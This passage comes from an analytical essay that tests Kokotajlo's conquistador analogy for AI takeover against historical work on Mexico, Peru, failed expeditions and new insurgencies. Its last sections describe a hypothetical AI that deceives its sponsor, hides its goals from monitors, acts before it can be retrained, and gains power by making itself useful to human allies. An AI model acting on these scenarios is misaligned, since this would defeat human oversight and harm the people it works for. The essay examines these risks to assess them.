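Historians object that Cortés's 500 men did not conquer Mexico alone. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the attackers in the final siege. About 1,000 Spaniards were there at the end. Kokotajlo's own figures, 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, give a share of 0.5 to 1.2 percent.

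These allies had their own reasons for fighting. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought the Spaniards for about 20 days in 1519 before joining them with 10,000 to 20,000 warriors, the archaeologist David Carballo told Learn for *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans out of the capital and killed hundreds of them. The Tlaxcalans then demanded more in return for renewing the alliance, according to Noticonquista (2021), a history project at Mexico's national university. It calls the story that they acted under Cortés's orders almost fictional.

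The allies could also leave. In late June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of those present, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allies went home, then came back in July, when hunger and disease had weakened the city.

Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* argues that indigenous people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Dyck's review of eight recent books, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), says that even asking how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires is misleading.

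Kokotajlo agrees that the allies were important. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said they made up 98 percent of Cortés's army and described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings more allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone at once.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about who was using whom, and in August 1521 that was still unclear. Restall's Oxford University Press essay describes two indigenous city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, as the powers best placed to dominate the region. The wars of conquest went on for another 26 years, and thousands more Spaniards arrived during that time, so Kokotajlo's point that the conquerors had little help from home fits the siege better than the decades after it. But the Spaniards did end up ruling Mexico.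 In the historians' version, the conquest was slower and much less impressive militarily, and it is a closer parallel to the danger Kokotajlo has in mind, in which a newcomer joins other people's quarrels as a useful ally and eventually rules all of them.

### Cajamarca, smallpox and civil war

Pizarro's 168 men ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the town of Cajamarca on 16 November 1532 (Brown University, *The Spanish Conquest*). World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* puts Atahualpa's army at 80,000, or more than 470 for each Spaniard. The Spaniards did not defeat that army, most of which was outside the town and held back once they had captured him. Covey (2019) complains in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* that popular books, above all Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, exaggerate the battle, which more cautious historians treat as one important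 moment in a long conquest. By Kokotajlo's own account, Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

Pizarro also arrived at a very good time. The previous Inca ruler, Huayna Capac, had died a few years earlier, probably of smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* dates his death to 1525, and World History Encyclopedia dates it to 1528. Two of his sons fought over the succession, and one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won when Pizarro reached him.

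After readers argued that disease was important, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such takeovers happen at least in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. He argues that Afonso succeeded without any epidemic or civil war, that Cortés and Pizarro would still have been hopelessly outnumbered even if disease had killed 90 percent of their opponents, and that civil wars are common anyway.

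The evidence from Mexico is mixed. Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans, entered the capital and taken its ruler Moctezuma hostage before smallpox arrived in 1520. But he then lost the city, and captured it only after the disease had killed Moctezuma's successor and many of its defenders.

The caveat seems right for Peru. Civil wars may be common in general, but Osprey Publishing's *The Inca Civil War* calls this one the first in Inca history. The argument about numbers also assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population. But an empire that loses its ruler and then fights a civil war over his successor can lose far more of its ability to act than its fall in population would suggest.

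Afonso is Kokotajlo's best answer to the objection that disease explains the European conquests, but Afonso's were much more limited. He wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. He also had not completed his plan by 1513, although Kokotajlo writes that he had. His attack on Aden failed that year, and Portugal never managed to close the Red Sea to rival traders.

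### The expeditions that failed

The conquistadors had quite a few failed attempts, although Kokotajlo writes that they did not have many and denies that he picked only the successes. An American history textbook from Macmillan describes the first three failures in the table, a second Macmillan textbook covers de Soto and Coronado, and Dyck discusses the other two.

| Leader | Date | Destination | Result |
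|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Ponce de León | 1521 | Florida | The Calusa people fatally wounded him |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón | 1526 | Atlantic coast of North America | Disease and local attacks soon ended his settlement |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | 1528 | Gulf coast | Shipwrecked near Galveston, Texas |
| The Welsers, a German banking family | 1528–56 | Venezuela | Lost the colony |
| Pedro de Alvarado | 1534–35 | Northern Inca empire | Many died crossing the Andes, and rival Spaniards had arrived first |
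| Hernando de Soto | 1539–42 | Southeastern North America | Died after three years without finding a rich empire |
| Francisco Vásquez de Coronado | 1540–42 | Southwestern North America | Did not find the golden cities he was looking for |

The list can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it omits other successful conquests, such as the conquest of Guatemala. When someone asked about failed conquistadors after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones. This is a reasonable reply, since de Soto had no such empire to conquer.

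But de Soto's failure counts against the idea that experience and cunning made the difference. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, and he took more than 600 men to North America, over three times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He took chiefs hostage just as Pizarro had taken Atahualpa, but no chief in North America controlled anything like the Inca empire. Narváez and Alvarado were veterans too, of the war in Mexico, where Narváez commanded the force that Cortés defeated.

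Peoples without a central ruler generally held out longer. Carballo points out that the Spaniards took decades to beat the Chichimecs of northern Mexico and did not conquer some Maya city-states until the end of the seventeenth century. Humanity has nearly 200 governments and no central ruler, which probably offers some protection but also gives an outsider many rivalries in which it could take sides.

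### Refuge, supporters, time and a sponsor

A new AI would have some of the advantages that help insurgents survive (a refuge, supporters, time and a sponsor) and lack others.

It would start without a refuge, because it would run on machines that other people own and repair, and could turn off.

The AI would have a sponsor from the beginning, because a company or government would be paying for its hardware and electricity. Few rebel groups start with anything comparable. But the AI would also have to fight or deceive this sponsor, and insurgents usually lose once their sponsor abandons them.

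Cortés and Pizarro claimed to represent a large state, and Kokotajlo concedes that this claim may have been crucial in getting local rulers to receive them. An AI acting against its makers would have no state behind it, although it could still pretend to be acting for someone powerful.

Delay could help or hurt a weaker AI. It might be more patient than any government, but developers often replace or retrain their models within a year. An AI that expected this might have to act while still weak, unless it thought its successors would share its goals.

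The AI's human supporters are the most important part of Kokotajlo's argument. He imagines a war between humans who have AI advisers and humans who don't, rather than one between humans and robots. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. Like the Tlaxcalans, the people on that side would be fighting for their own reasons. They could bargain or leave as long as the AI needed them, as the Tlaxcalans did in 1520 and other allies did in 1521. That would protect them only if they noticed in time that the AI needed them less.

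An AI that was smarter than its opponents but much poorer would have good reason to avoid open war. In stories where a new AI attacks the world's armies, it makes a mistake that most people in its position would avoid. Hoel's chess game, in which a superintelligence has only its king and pawns, leaves out the alternatives to open war, because a chess player cannot postpone the game, hide their skill or persuade the other side's pieces to switch sides. Kokotajlo also expects an AI takeover to be mostly non-military.

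If he is right, the win rates from asymmetric wars are weak evidence about the danger. The strategy is risky for the AI, though, because an AI that gained influence by being useful would have to remain useful, perhaps for years, and during that time the people it worked for could still discover its goals.

### How often rebels fail at the start

Most datasets include a rebel group only once it has killed people or lost members in battle, so they miss many groups that failed while still weak. For *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), Lewis tried to find every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, and counted 16. The government destroyed 12 of them or drove them across a border before they had held a base in the country for more than a month or two.

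The other four became serious threats, which *Initiating Insurgency*, a summary of the same research, defines as keeping a base for three months with at least 100 troops. None of the four took power. If a quarter of new groups survive this stage and 28.5 percent of the survivors then win, about 7 percent of new groups will win. The two figures come from very different samples, so this is only a rough illustration, but 7 percent is a better starting point for a new AI than 28.5 percent.

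The Correlates of War data include only one of the 16 groups, the Lord's Resistance Army, and date its war to 1993, five years after it formed. Uganda does not seem unusual in how many groups the datasets omit. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports in a review of the book that Lewis also identified 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Only 32 percent of them appear in the dataset that PRIO produces with Uppsala University.

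A group that starts out weak can still win. Yoweri Museveni, the president these Ugandan groups were fighting, had taken power in 1986 with a rebel army that began with a few dozen men.

Lewis thinks survival at this stage depends mainly on secrecy. A new group is so small that even a weak state can destroy it once the state knows who the members are and where to find them. People living nearby usually know, and the group may be destroyed if just a few of them tell the government. Strong states have few rebellions partly because they are well informed about their villages, so most would-be rebels expect to be caught and never try.

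A new AI would be much more exposed than a Ugandan rebel. Its developers can record everything it writes and examine its internal workings, while no government has ever been able to watch a village that closely. But developers can interpret only part of what happens inside a model, whereas villagers understood what they were seeing when armed strangers came to the forest. Lewis limits her argument to the rural areas of weak states, so it may not apply to AI at all. If it does, it suggests humans have their best chance while the AI is still weak, provided they can recognize the threat and are willing to act on it.

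Good monitoring could also make it harder to tell whether an AI is harmless. A would-be rebel who expects to be caught behaves like any other citizen, and an AI that expected to be caught might behave like a harmless one. Such rebels usually stay weak, because they can't become stronger without recruiting and arming themselves, which gives them away. But an AI could become stronger because people found it useful and gave it more to control.
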